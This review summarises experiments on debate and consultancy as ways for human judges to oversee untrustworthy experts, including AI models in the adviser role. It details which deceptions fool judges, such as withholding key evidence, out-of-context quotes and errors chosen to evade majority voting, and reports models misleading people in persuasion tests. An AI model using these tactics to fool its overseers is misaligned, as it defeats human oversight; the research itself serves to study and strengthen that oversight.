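In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) first cut each question from four options to two. They kept the correct answer and a wrong one that hurried readers had often chosen or that careful readers had named as the best distractor.

They then hired 14 writers through the freelancing site Upwork, from 24 who had finished a paid test. A writer read the whole text and argued for one of the two options in at most 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotes of up to 250 characters each. Nobody told the writers to lie, since they didn't learn which option was correct until the judges had voted. But they had read the text, and about half the time they had to defend an answer that a careful reader would reject.

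Writers earned $18 per text, plus 10 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a correct answer and 50 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a wrong one. Including bonuses, they earned about $21 an hour. If judges are right 70% of the time, the average bonus per judge is 7 cents for a correct answer and 15 cents for a wrong one. The pay therefore rewarded successful deception well, provided the writer could work out which answers were wrong.

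The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. Some saw only the text, some also saw the writers' quotes, and some saw the text, the quotes and the arguments. Clicking a quote took the judge to its place in the story. Judges could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds with the full text and any quotes or arguments, and another 30 seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for each correct answer.

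The published data cover 1,472 questions about 112 texts. Three people judged each question in each condition, which makes roughly 13,000 judgements. Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy according to which readers had found the wrong option tempting:

| What the judge saw | Tempting to hurried and careful readers | Tempting to hurried readers only | Tempting to careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
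| Text | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Text and quotes | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Text, quotes and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The first column of figures covers about half the questions. Overall accuracy was therefore between 65% and 69% with the text alone. It rose to about 73% with quotes, but fell to 70% or 71% when arguments were added to the quotes.

Parrish and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. Each condition had about 4,400 judgements. If these were independent, chance alone could shift the difference between two conditions by about two percentage points either way. A drop of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that the arguments did harm, but much stronger evidence that they didn't help much.

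### The alien ship

The group's second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. The paper includes one randomly chosen question with everything the writers produced for it. In the story, a robot ship is carrying a group of people off to its alien masters, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. In both answer options, the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, but in the wrong one it is delivering them to bounty hunters.

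| | For the correct answer (its masters) | For the wrong answer (bounty hunters) |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | The machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. It gives in and turns back when one of them, Kane, threatens to kill everyone. The story never mentions bounty hunters. | The machine has several masters, and they want their captives unharmed, as bounty hunters usually do. Kane hints at this when he asks what the machine's words indicate. |
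| Counter-argument | Nobody in the story mentions bounty hunters. The machine says its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. | The other argument is deceptive because it leaves out the masters' ill intent. The masters, who are probably bounty hunters judging by the context, set up the ship as a trap, and the passengers are caught in it "like rabbits in a snare". |

The quotes for the wrong answer are genuine, and the ship is a trap. But the first writer inferred the bounty hunters solely by treating an open question of Kane's as a hint. The second writer repeats this inference, citing only unspecified "context clues", and accuses the honest side of hiding something.

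### A round of counter-arguments

New Upwork writers (ten according to the paper's main text, twelve according to its appendix) wrote the counter-arguments. Each read the text and attacked one of the arguments left over from the first study. They earned $18 per text, plus a bonus that depended on the answer they defended. If it was correct, they earned 20 cents for each judge who chose it, and if it was wrong, they earned 75 cents for each judge who chose it or abstained.

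Parrish and colleagues also wanted better judges. They hired 32 freelancers, many of them with experience as teachers, writers or lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges could see the text and had five minutes for each judgement. They gave one answer after the first round and another after the second, on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. At first, the pay made it worthwhile for judges to abstain when they were less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

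| Worth abstaining below | What the judge saw besides the text | Round | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Quotes | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| 60% | Quotes | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% | Quotes and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| 60% | Quotes and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
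| 75% | Quotes | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| 75% | Quotes | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% | Quotes and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| 75% | Quotes and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Under the lower threshold, judges who read arguments gave wrong answers about three percentage points more often, and the counter-arguments did not correct this. Under the higher threshold, the arguments made almost no difference to errors. The share of correct answers rose by about four points in the second round, but it also rose by more than three for judges who saw no arguments, so the counter-arguments can account for little of the rise.

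None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. The paper doesn't give the number of judgements or any confidence intervals, and the degrees of freedom in its main test imply that the analysis compared only 13 judges. A study of that size could easily miss a real effect of a few points in either direction. The result agrees with the larger first study, which also found slightly lower accuracy with arguments.

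### Why the arguments didn't help

More time to read the arguments seems unlikely to have made them helpful. Judges in the first study did show signs of haste. The median judge took 54 seconds with quotes and 57 seconds with quotes and arguments. Two arguments of 500 characters take around 40 seconds to read, so judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story. But most judges finished before the 90 seconds were up, and pilot judges did about equally well with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. The second study allowed five minutes, which was enough time for the arguments, going by how long judges had taken in its pilot, and accuracy still didn't improve.

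Selective quotation probably fooled some judges, but it doesn't explain why adding arguments to the same quotes didn't help. Members of the group who read four of the texts closely found that writers defending wrong answers sometimes took facts out of context and sometimes lied, while those defending correct answers mostly built on the relevant passages. Yet half of the quotes in the first study came from writers defending wrong answers, and quotes still raised accuracy by at least four points. Judges could also click on a quote to read the text around it, which the judges in Ought's film-review experiment couldn't do.

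The honest arguments showed little sign of being weak. The same members of the group rated every argument for the four texts from 1 to 10, according to whether they could think of a better one. Arguments for correct answers averaged 7.5 and those for wrong answers 7.2. The counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1 respectively. These ratings suggest that both sides made a real effort. But the raters knew the story, and an argument that satisfied them may not convince someone who has barely seen the story.

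In the first study, judges also favored longer arguments. Every ten extra words made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an argument's answer, even though arguments for correct answers were no longer than the others. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges who said they had read the quotes were more accurate than those who hadn't, but there was no such difference for reading the arguments.

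Some of the questions may have been poorly suited to debate. One asks what showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The correct answer is that he doesn't expect anyone at a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity, and the wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. Parrish and colleagues thought the task was especially hard for questions of interpretation like this one, where both answers have some support. A commenter on Bowman's post suggested that a question with good arguments on both sides must be a bad question. Bowman replied that one of the arguments was usually quite misleading, and that readers with enough time could generally tell which answer was right.

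On whether judges needed to ask questions, the two studies have no evidence, because no judge could ask any.

### Whether this was debate

After the first study, Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns, because the two writers had worked separately and neither could point out what was wrong with the other's argument. Bowman called the result "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. He added in the comments that a single round would require an extremely careful judge, but that several rounds should require less care, especially if the judge could influence their course.

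Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who had both worked on OpenAI's debates, also commented. Christiano strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions, and said that if they couldn't, he would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning. Barnes also guessed that the problem was too little depth. But she reported that her own team had tried debates about a short story and concluded that they wouldn't work reliably, for two reasons that more turns wouldn't obviously address. People often can't say which words made them think that a story implies something. Their evidence may also be spread over many quotes that each prove little, so an honest debater has to estimate how much each quote adds.

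The second study answered the objection only in part. It added a rebuttal, and 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers did respond to the argument they were attacking. But the first-round arguments came from an earlier study without rebuttals, so the prospect of a rebuttal couldn't have discouraged their writers from lying. No one had to defend an argument after it was attacked, either. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension questions. Bowman's own conclusion was narrower, as he remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with so little time and discussion.

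The same group soon ran live debates on similar questions, and judges did better with these than with a single adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives three possible reasons why the result differed from that of 2022. The debates continued until the judge was satisfied, so debaters always had to anticipate another reply. Judges could ask questions. They also couldn't open the story, whereas the 2022 judges may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments. Because all three conditions changed together, along with the choice of questions, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

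Later work with language models as debaters suggests that hiding the story from judges makes a difference. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models write three fixed rounds of argument about QuALITY stories. Human judges, who could neither read the stories nor ask questions, were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the options. Some of that gain must come from the quotes in the arguments, since quotes alone had helped in 2022. But judges who could question a single adviser, who also supplied quotes, were right only 78% of the time.

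Adding a rebuttal may help less than Christiano and Bowman hoped. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges of debates between trained models were as accurate after one turn as after two.

Fixed arguments have also helped people on another subject. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) showed people three-round debates between AI models about science and technology. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The starting point was low partly by design, because about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues attribute the 2022 failures to short debates "without full information access". That description is loose, because the writers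 had the whole story and the judges could open it too.

The group published its 2022 arguments, so anyone could test the explanation based on skimming. The test would compare judges who see the quotes and arguments with judges who see only the quotes, with neither set able to open the stories.

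## Live debates and single advisers with trained debaters (New York University, 2023)

The writers in New York University's 2022 studies never had to answer a judge's questions or defend their arguments against attack. For its next experiment, the group recruited people with practice at both. From February to August 2023, Michael and colleagues had 19 people hold written debates, in rounds, about stories the judge couldn't read. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The same people served as debaters and judges.

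The questions again came from QuALITY, but only its hardest part. Most readers with 45 seconds to search the story had got them wrong, and every reader without a time limit had got them right. The untimed readers had also said that a sentence or two of context wouldn't be enough to answer them. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. All were fiction, so general knowledge rarely helped, and in 91% of debates the judge started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

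### How a debate ran

1. The judge read the question and two possible answers, and stated a probability for each.
2. Both debaters wrote an opening statement at the same time. It could be 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The software highlighted genuine quotes and showed where in the story they came from.
3. The judge gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see, and either ended the debate or continued it with questions and requests.
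4. In later rounds the debaters wrote one after the other, so the second could respond to the first.

The debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, so the dishonest debater had to invent a reading of the story without first seeing the honest one. Dishonest debaters tended to take longer to write their speeches, so the judge saw neither speech until both were ready.

In pilots in autumn 2022, the group had tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters stopped when both agreed to. Nobody cleared up judges' basic confusions, and debaters could end up arguing the same point repeatedly. Honest debaters often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. This is only informal evidence, but it fits Bowman's guess that debates work better when the judge can influence their course.

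One debate concerned "The Cool War", a story about a Russian spy called Pashkov who sells small arms to some Cubans. The judge had to decide why he sold them. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater had an excellent quote from Pashkov, who tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the first round, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer.

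The judge then asked the honest debater how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The debater quoted a line in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. The dishonest debater could not counter this, and the judge ended the debate after three rounds, assigning 99% probability to the correct answer.

### Scoring the judge's probabilities

Michael and colleagues scored judges by log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge assigned to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Scores are zero or below, and higher is better.

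| Final probability on the chosen answer | Score if it is correct | Score if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 |

The judge in the debate about Pashkov continued for two more rounds after the first, which lowered the judge's score by 0.10 to about −0.11. If the chosen answer had been wrong, the score would have been −6.74.

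This rule rewards judges for reporting their actual confidence. A judge who is right 70% of the time averages −0.88 by saying 70%, but −1.10 by saying 90%, which is worse than the −1 they would get by saying 50% at the start and stopping there.

A debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. The dishonest debater in the Pashkov debate got −6.64, but would have got −1.32 if the judge had given their answer 40%. Even a dishonest debater who couldn't win therefore had a reason to keep the judge uncertain. The scoring did not penalize length, because a penalty would have rewarded debaters who expected to lose for losing quickly.

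The scores determined only the rankings on three leaderboards, one each for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. Judges earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the project, Bowman (2023) described the incentives as "cookies and praise".

### One adviser and no opponent

The group compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. The judge knew this, saw both answers, and could question the consultant for as many rounds as they liked. The consultant could write 1,500 characters per round, including 500 of quotes, as much as two debaters combined.

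A dishonest consultant, who advises the judge alone, is harder to catch than a dishonest debater. In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and looks for passages the liar left out. A consultant chooses every quote, so the judge learns nothing from the lack of objections and has to guess what is missing and ask for it.

The same question about Pashkov shows how hard that is. A consultant defending the wrong answer kept returning to the line about disturbances near the United States. The judge asked what a debater for the other answer would cite. The consultant mentioned that the police had found the Cubans with a cache of weapons, but presented this as Pashkov's partners getting caught. The consultant's quote stopped just before the Cubans' complaint that they had been "framed by a fat little Russian".

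The judge then asked for a plot summary, the first 500 characters of the story and the last 500, none of which contained the invoice. After eleven rounds the judge put 60% on the wrong answer and remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence. By the same counting as before, the judge's score was −1.82.

Careful questioning sometimes led judges to the correct answer. In a consultancy about "Muck Man", a story in which doctors alter people's bodies to suit other planets, the consultant claimed that the main benefit of becoming such a "changeling" was superhuman powers. The judge noticed a gap between two quotes and asked the consultant to fill it. The consultant supplied the words on either side but left out "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling" until the judge insisted. It took the judge nine rounds to reach 90% on the correct answer, which was efficient labour and shorter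 prison sentences.

Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's ratings. Such training can reward answers that only look good, and it might even produce a model that sets out to deceive, as a dishonest consultant does.

However, a real model may be right much more than half the time, which makes consultancy an easy standard for debate to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) makes this criticism, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that consultancy can be artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it wouldn't endorse. The 2024 paper also tested "open consultancy", in which a model picks its own answer. The judges, also models, were equally convinced whether it had picked the right answer or the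 wrong one, so open consultancy doesn't solve the problem of a confidently wrong adviser.

### Judges' accuracy with and without an opponent

The group collected 413 judgements, 250 of them with human experts. In the other 163, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 took the experts' place.

| Experts | Format | Judgements | Correct | Rounds | Characters quoted per round | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
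| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25 (p = 0.04). The percentages in the error analysis imply 24 wrong verdicts in the debates and 25 in the consultancies. One more mistake in the debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. The data are compatible with an advantage for debate from almost nothing to about 20 points.

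The judgements also weren't independent, because the 154 debates covered only about 107 questions from 54 stories. Michael and colleagues checked whether particular stories or questions largely decided the outcome and found little sign that they did. When they allowed for differences in skill between judges, the p-value was 0.049.

Debates were also more efficient. They took about two thirds as many rounds as consultancies and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8%. The judge's reading probably fell by less, because two debaters together wrote more per round than one consultant. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,600 characters of argument per debate and 4,000 per consultancy.

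The average judge of a consultancy scored below −1, so they would have done better on the leaderboard by declaring 50% at the start. The low score is partly due to the penalty for extra rounds and partly due to how heavily the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes.

Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If half of the 96 consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates, so adding an opponent lowers accuracy slightly when the adviser is honest and raises it a great deal when the adviser lies. On these numbers, consultancy would match debate only if the consultant argued for the correct answer 85% to 90% of the time. This assumes that judges would not trust such a consultant more, although they would have good reason to.

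Debaters who had read the stories considered some of the official answers arguable or wrong. For example, the official answer to a question about two doctors' specialties was "Unknown", although the story says that they practise medicine and surgery. Michael and colleagues estimated that even perfect judges could have reached only about 92.5% accuracy. The two most accurate judges made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged, and the better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time.

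### What went wrong in the mistaken verdicts

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A single case could have several. These were the main ones:

| Cause | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| The honest expert didn't present important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
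| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest expert | 20% | 38% |
| The dishonest expert played on a false intuition of the judge's | 24% | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| The experts didn't respond to each other | 0% | 21% |
| The judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| The question was faulty | 4% | 13% |

In 13 of the 25 consultancies where the judge reached the wrong answer, a dishonest consultant kept the decisive evidence from the judge, as in the Pashkov case. In debates, the evidence was missing because the honest debater failed to quote it or quoted something weaker.

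Judges also ended some debates too early. In a debate about a story called "The Avenger", the dishonest debater argued that the narrator had become a creature of pure logic. The honest debater cited the tear on the narrator's cheek as he killed a man, but the judge chose the dishonest debater's answer after one round, before the honest debater could reply to the case for cold logic. In another 8% of the mistaken debates, the judge changed their mind and ended the debate immediately, before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations.

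The debater assigned the correct answer, called the honest debater, could also lose by lying. In the story "Stalemate in Space", a woman named Evelyn deceives a telepath called Perat. The honest debater claimed that another woman had shot Evelyn's father. The dishonest debater pointed out that no quote placed anyone else on the balcony, and the judge gave the wrong answer a 99% probability. In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule automatically against a debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because their debaters could make mistakes, but judges usually ruled that way anyway, which in this debate counted against the correct answer.

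Judges were overconfident when most certain. In human debates where they stated at least 95% confidence, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who says 99% and is right 88% of the time scores −0.81 on average before any penalty for length, compared with −0.53 for saying 88%. The leaderboard therefore gave judges a reason to be more cautious, and feedback after every debate should have shown them their mistakes, but they remained overconfident.

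When their stated confidence was below 90%, judges were generally too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies. The average gap between their final stated confidence and their accuracy was 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. So judges were wrong more often in consultancies without being correspondingly less confident. Bowman found it worrying that after months of practice judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

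The obfuscated arguments seen in OpenAI's experiments weren't a significant problem in these debates. One likely reason is that a short quote could often settle a dispute about a story, whereas a physics argument might have no single passage that exposed the error. The New York debates are therefore much stronger evidence about liars who hide or twist evidence than about liars who build arguments too complicated to check.

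### GPT-4 in the experts' place

GPT-4, a leading model when the group tested it in the summer of 2023, was poor at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant, compared with 60% with a dishonest human one. GPT-4 was also less convincing than people when honest. Judges were right only 74% of the time with an honest GPT-4 consultant, less often than with a dishonest one.

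Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell GPT-4 was lying when it lied badly, but were left unsure when it was honest because they never saw an obvious lie. Judges also learned that they could sometimes get it to reveal the correct answer by asking it to summarize the whole story or by asking about the answer it was supposed to be attacking. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as people did. Repeats made up 35% of the quoted text in its debates and 26% in its consultancies, compared with 3% and 2% for people.

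Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate but lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, which suggests that more skilled experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. If this pattern held for still more capable experts, debate would become safer as models improved, while relying on a single adviser would become more dangerous.

The evidence for this pattern is weak, because neither six-point change is statistically significant. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five for debate and one time in three for consultancy. The evidence that people lied better than GPT-4 when working alone is stronger, since a gap as large as the one between 60% and 87% would rarely arise by chance in samples of this size. But GPT-4's general ability may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful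 and honest, which may have made it bad at lying in particular.

Michael and colleagues base a second argument about skill on their error analysis. They expect more skilled honest debaters to avoid the missed evidence that contributed to 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, and more skilled dishonest consultants to hide evidence even better. The prediction about consultants seems safe, but the one about debaters leaves out that dishonest debaters would improve too, as the researchers acknowledge. These debates don't show which side would gain more.

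Later experiments with models as experts mostly support the same conclusion, though the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that in one of them the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

### Nineteen people who learned from one another

The group planned the experiment as it went along. It developed consultancy, the single-adviser format, only in June 2023 and added GPT-4 in July, so everyone had months of practice at debates before they judged consultancies. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from familiarity. The timing could also have favored consultancy, because by then judges knew the stories' style and the usual tricks. The participants also changed over the months, and the group didn't assign debates and consultancies at random over the same period.

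Because the same people judged and lied, each side learned what the other was likely to do. In regular feedback sessions, they reviewed wrong verdicts. Judges learned to ask for passages by position, including parts of the story the consultant hadn't covered, and not to trust someone merely for being cooperative. Dishonest consultants learned to claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or to appear to comply with the judge's request. These sessions probably made both the lying and the judging better than a first attempt by strangers would have been, but they also make it harder to say how an untrained judge would do. Bowman said the debaters had come in for several hours a week over several months.

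Six of the nineteen were researchers on the project who knew what it was testing, and members of the team took part as debaters and judges. Participants couldn't see who else was in a debate until it was over, which limits favouritism, but in such a small pool they may have recognised one another's style.

The dishonest debaters of 2023 had no reason to lie except to place well in a ranking, whereas the 2022 writers had earned a bonus for each judge they misled. Some of the 2023 debaters gave up. In a debate about a planet's inhabitants, one eventually wrote, "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy". The judge put 99% on the other answer. Michael and colleagues published this exchange in a random sample of five human debates, so giving up may not have been very rare.

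When a dishonest debater gives up, the result counts as a success for debate, although it shows only that this debater stopped trying. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or abandoned them too soon. The same may be true of the dishonest consultants, but this matters less to the case for debate over consultancy, because consultants who tried harder would presumably have made consultancy look even worse.

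### Later experiments with human liars

Since 2023, researchers have mostly given the dishonest role to models. Carro and colleagues, for example, used 507 human judgements but had Claude Opus 4.5 play every debater and consultant. No later study seems to have repeated the New York comparison with people in all the roles, but two projects asked people to mislead someone.

In the larger one, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online and made 354 of them persuaders. Each persuader chatted live with someone taking a ten-question quiz of trivia, questions about illusions and forecasts. Each question had one correct and one wrong answer, and the researchers chose at random which one the persuader should steer the quiz taker towards. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders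 earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing.

This setup is close to consultancy, with a lone adviser who lies about half the time. Quiz takers chose the answer that human persuaders argued for on 85% of questions when it was correct and on 35% when it was wrong. They were therefore right about 65% of the time when a person tried to mislead them, slightly more often than the New York judges with dishonest consultants. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a quiz taker might already know the answer and the persuader had no hidden text to quote from or conceal.

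Liu and colleagues also gave the persuader's role to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It misled quiz takers on 46% of questions, about ten percentage points more than human persuaders did, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Claude's influence faded over repeated questions, while human persuaders' influence did not. In the New York University experiments, people had been much better than GPT-4 at lying as single advisers. The tasks differed, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that later models lie as badly as GPT-4 did.

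The second project was a small experiment among users of the forum LessWrong. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a human player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with advice from three people. Zane advised honestly and the other two tried to mislead the player, who didn't know which was which. Unlike the debaters in New York, the honest adviser was outnumbered, and the player had to choose moves in a live game instead of picking between two fixed answers. The chess setup also requires advisers to be more skilled than the player, so it tests a gap in ability, which hiding a story from a judge doesn't create. But one game can't show how often such advisers succeed.

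## What judges caught and missed, and how planted errors differ from accidents

The six experiments differ in who lied, who could answer the lie and what the judge was allowed to do.

| Experiment | Who lied | Who opposed the lie | What the judge could do | Outcome | Commonest successful deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's question game, 2019 | A participant rewarded for fooling judges | An honest expert who answered the same questions | Ask up to six questions and read 650 characters | No accuracy figure | Not reported; some lies won through other people's slips |
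| OpenAI's physics debates, 2019 | Mostly members of the research team | An honest debater who understood the problem | Read the debate or, under later rules, decide one disputed claim | No accuracy figure; even careful judges were unreliable | Dodging questions and, under later rules, using phrases with two meanings |
| Ought's film reviews, 2020 | An Ought employee who argued for a false claim | An honest expert who could only quote the review | Assess one step, without asking questions | Accepted 1 of 25 false claims and 10 of 24 true ones, with settings chosen afterwards | A gap in the argument, or a step too complex to judge |
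| OpenAI's obfuscated arguments, 2020 | Members of the research team | An honest debater who couldn't find the flaw | Decide one disputed claim | No success rate | One false step among many true ones |
| New York University's written arguments, 2022 | Freelance writers, paid most for winning with a wrong answer | A writer for the other answer | Search the story briefly, without asking questions | Arguments didn't help | Facts taken out of context |
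| New York University's live debates, 2023 | Mostly student debaters | An honest debater, or nobody in consultancy | Question the experts, without seeing the story | 84% correct in debate, 74% in consultancy | Playing on a false intuition in debate, withholding the key evidence in consultancy |

Only Ought and the New York group counted what went wrong, Ought for its film reviews and the New York group for its live debates. The other entries in the last column are based on researchers' impressions or a close reading of a few examples.

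Judges were good at catching lies that a short quotation could contradict, as in the debate about the spy Pashkov. They did much worse when the deception left something out, as in the consultancy about Pashkov and the argument about the film banned in China. Every quotation a judge could check in those two cases was accurate.

### Which differences the experiments tested

The 2023 experiment is the only one of the six that compared judges with and without an honest opponent. The comparison wasn't randomised, but the same people judged the same kind of questions in both formats, so it is better evidence for the value of an opponent than a comparison between any two rows of the table.

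A critic may help a judge only if the judge checks what the critic says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used language models in every role and let the judge see the whole programming or logic problem and a proposed answer. For three of five pairs of models, adding a critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to endorse a wrong answer. Debate didn't help with the other two pairs. In those pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did much less checking of its own once the critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a critic's argument can replace a judge's own checking.

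No experiment tested whether it matters that quotations are genuine. All four text-based experiments required genuine quotations, so none had a comparison group of experts who could invent them. The first New York study of 2022 measured the benefit of having quotations, not of verifying them. OpenAI's physics debates can't serve as the comparison because they also differed in subject.

None of the six compared judges who could ask questions with judges who couldn't, either. The New York group's pilots with silent judges offer only informal evidence that asking questions helps human judges. Preliminary tests for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used a language model as the judge, found no significant effect on accuracy from letting the judge ask questions.

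Two other contrasts each come from within a single study. Ought compared arguments with and without subclaims, and the New York group compared judgements before and after a round of counter-arguments. Neither found a clear difference.

### Why a chosen error is worse than a random one

A judge's average accuracy measures how well a procedure copes with errors that turn up by chance. A dishonest expert can choose the error.

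Take an invented case in which judges miss an average flaw 30% of the time and the hardest kind of flaw 80% of the time. To improve on this, the experimenters show each answer to three judges, who decide independently, and go with the majority. If each judge misses a flaw with probability *p*, the majority misses it with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With voting, the judges miss the average flaw 21.6% of the time (0.189 + 0.027) and the hardest kind 89.6% of the time (0.384 + 0.512). Voting makes them better at catching the average flaw but worse at catching the kind a liar would pick.

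Larger panels widen the gap. The last column below shows how each rule affects sound answers if a single judge wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| Rule | Average flaw missed | Hardest kind missed | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| Majority of nine | 9.9% | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| Three judges, any of whom can reject | 2.7% | 51.2% | 27.1% |

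A majority vote strengthens whatever most judges tend to do, so it helps only with flaws that each judge catches more than half the time. Letting any one judge reject the answer helps with both kinds of flaw, but it also rejects many sound answers. Ought's best setting in the film-review experiment worked much like this and had the same drawback.

Experimenters who tested only accidental flaws wouldn't notice the problem. Suppose a single judge misses 30% of accidental flaws on average, and one accidental flaw in twenty is of the hardest kind. The judge must then miss about 27% of the others. A majority vote of three judges misses 21.9% of all accidental flaws, so voting looks like a clear improvement. But voting also lets a dishonest expert who knows about the hardest kind win nine times in ten instead of eight.

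The calculation assumes that judges err independently. If they instead all miss the same 80% of the hardest flaws, a panel of any size will miss that 80% too, so voting doesn't help in that case either.

Real differences between kinds of flaw may be smaller than in this example. When judges in the first 2022 study saw only the story, they were wrong between 29.8% and 37.5% of the time, depending on which readers the wrong option had tempted. But these rates cover broad groups of questions, and a liar would look for the single question that judges were most likely to get wrong.

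### Misleading summaries

OpenAI ran two later projects in which some people planted errors and others looked for them. The material also contained accidental errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The same worker wrote both an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one.

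The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that took readers a long time to recognise. It might contradict a hard-to-find passage or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The worker also wrote down the intended flaw, usually just one. Other workers who hadn't seen the text then listed every fault they could find. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time.

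Workers found the planted flaw 27% of the time, with a standard error of five percentage points. When they could also choose from eight criticisms written by a language model, they found it 45% of the time. In summaries written by a model, where the flaws were accidental, workers found some fault 54% of the time without help and 78% with it.

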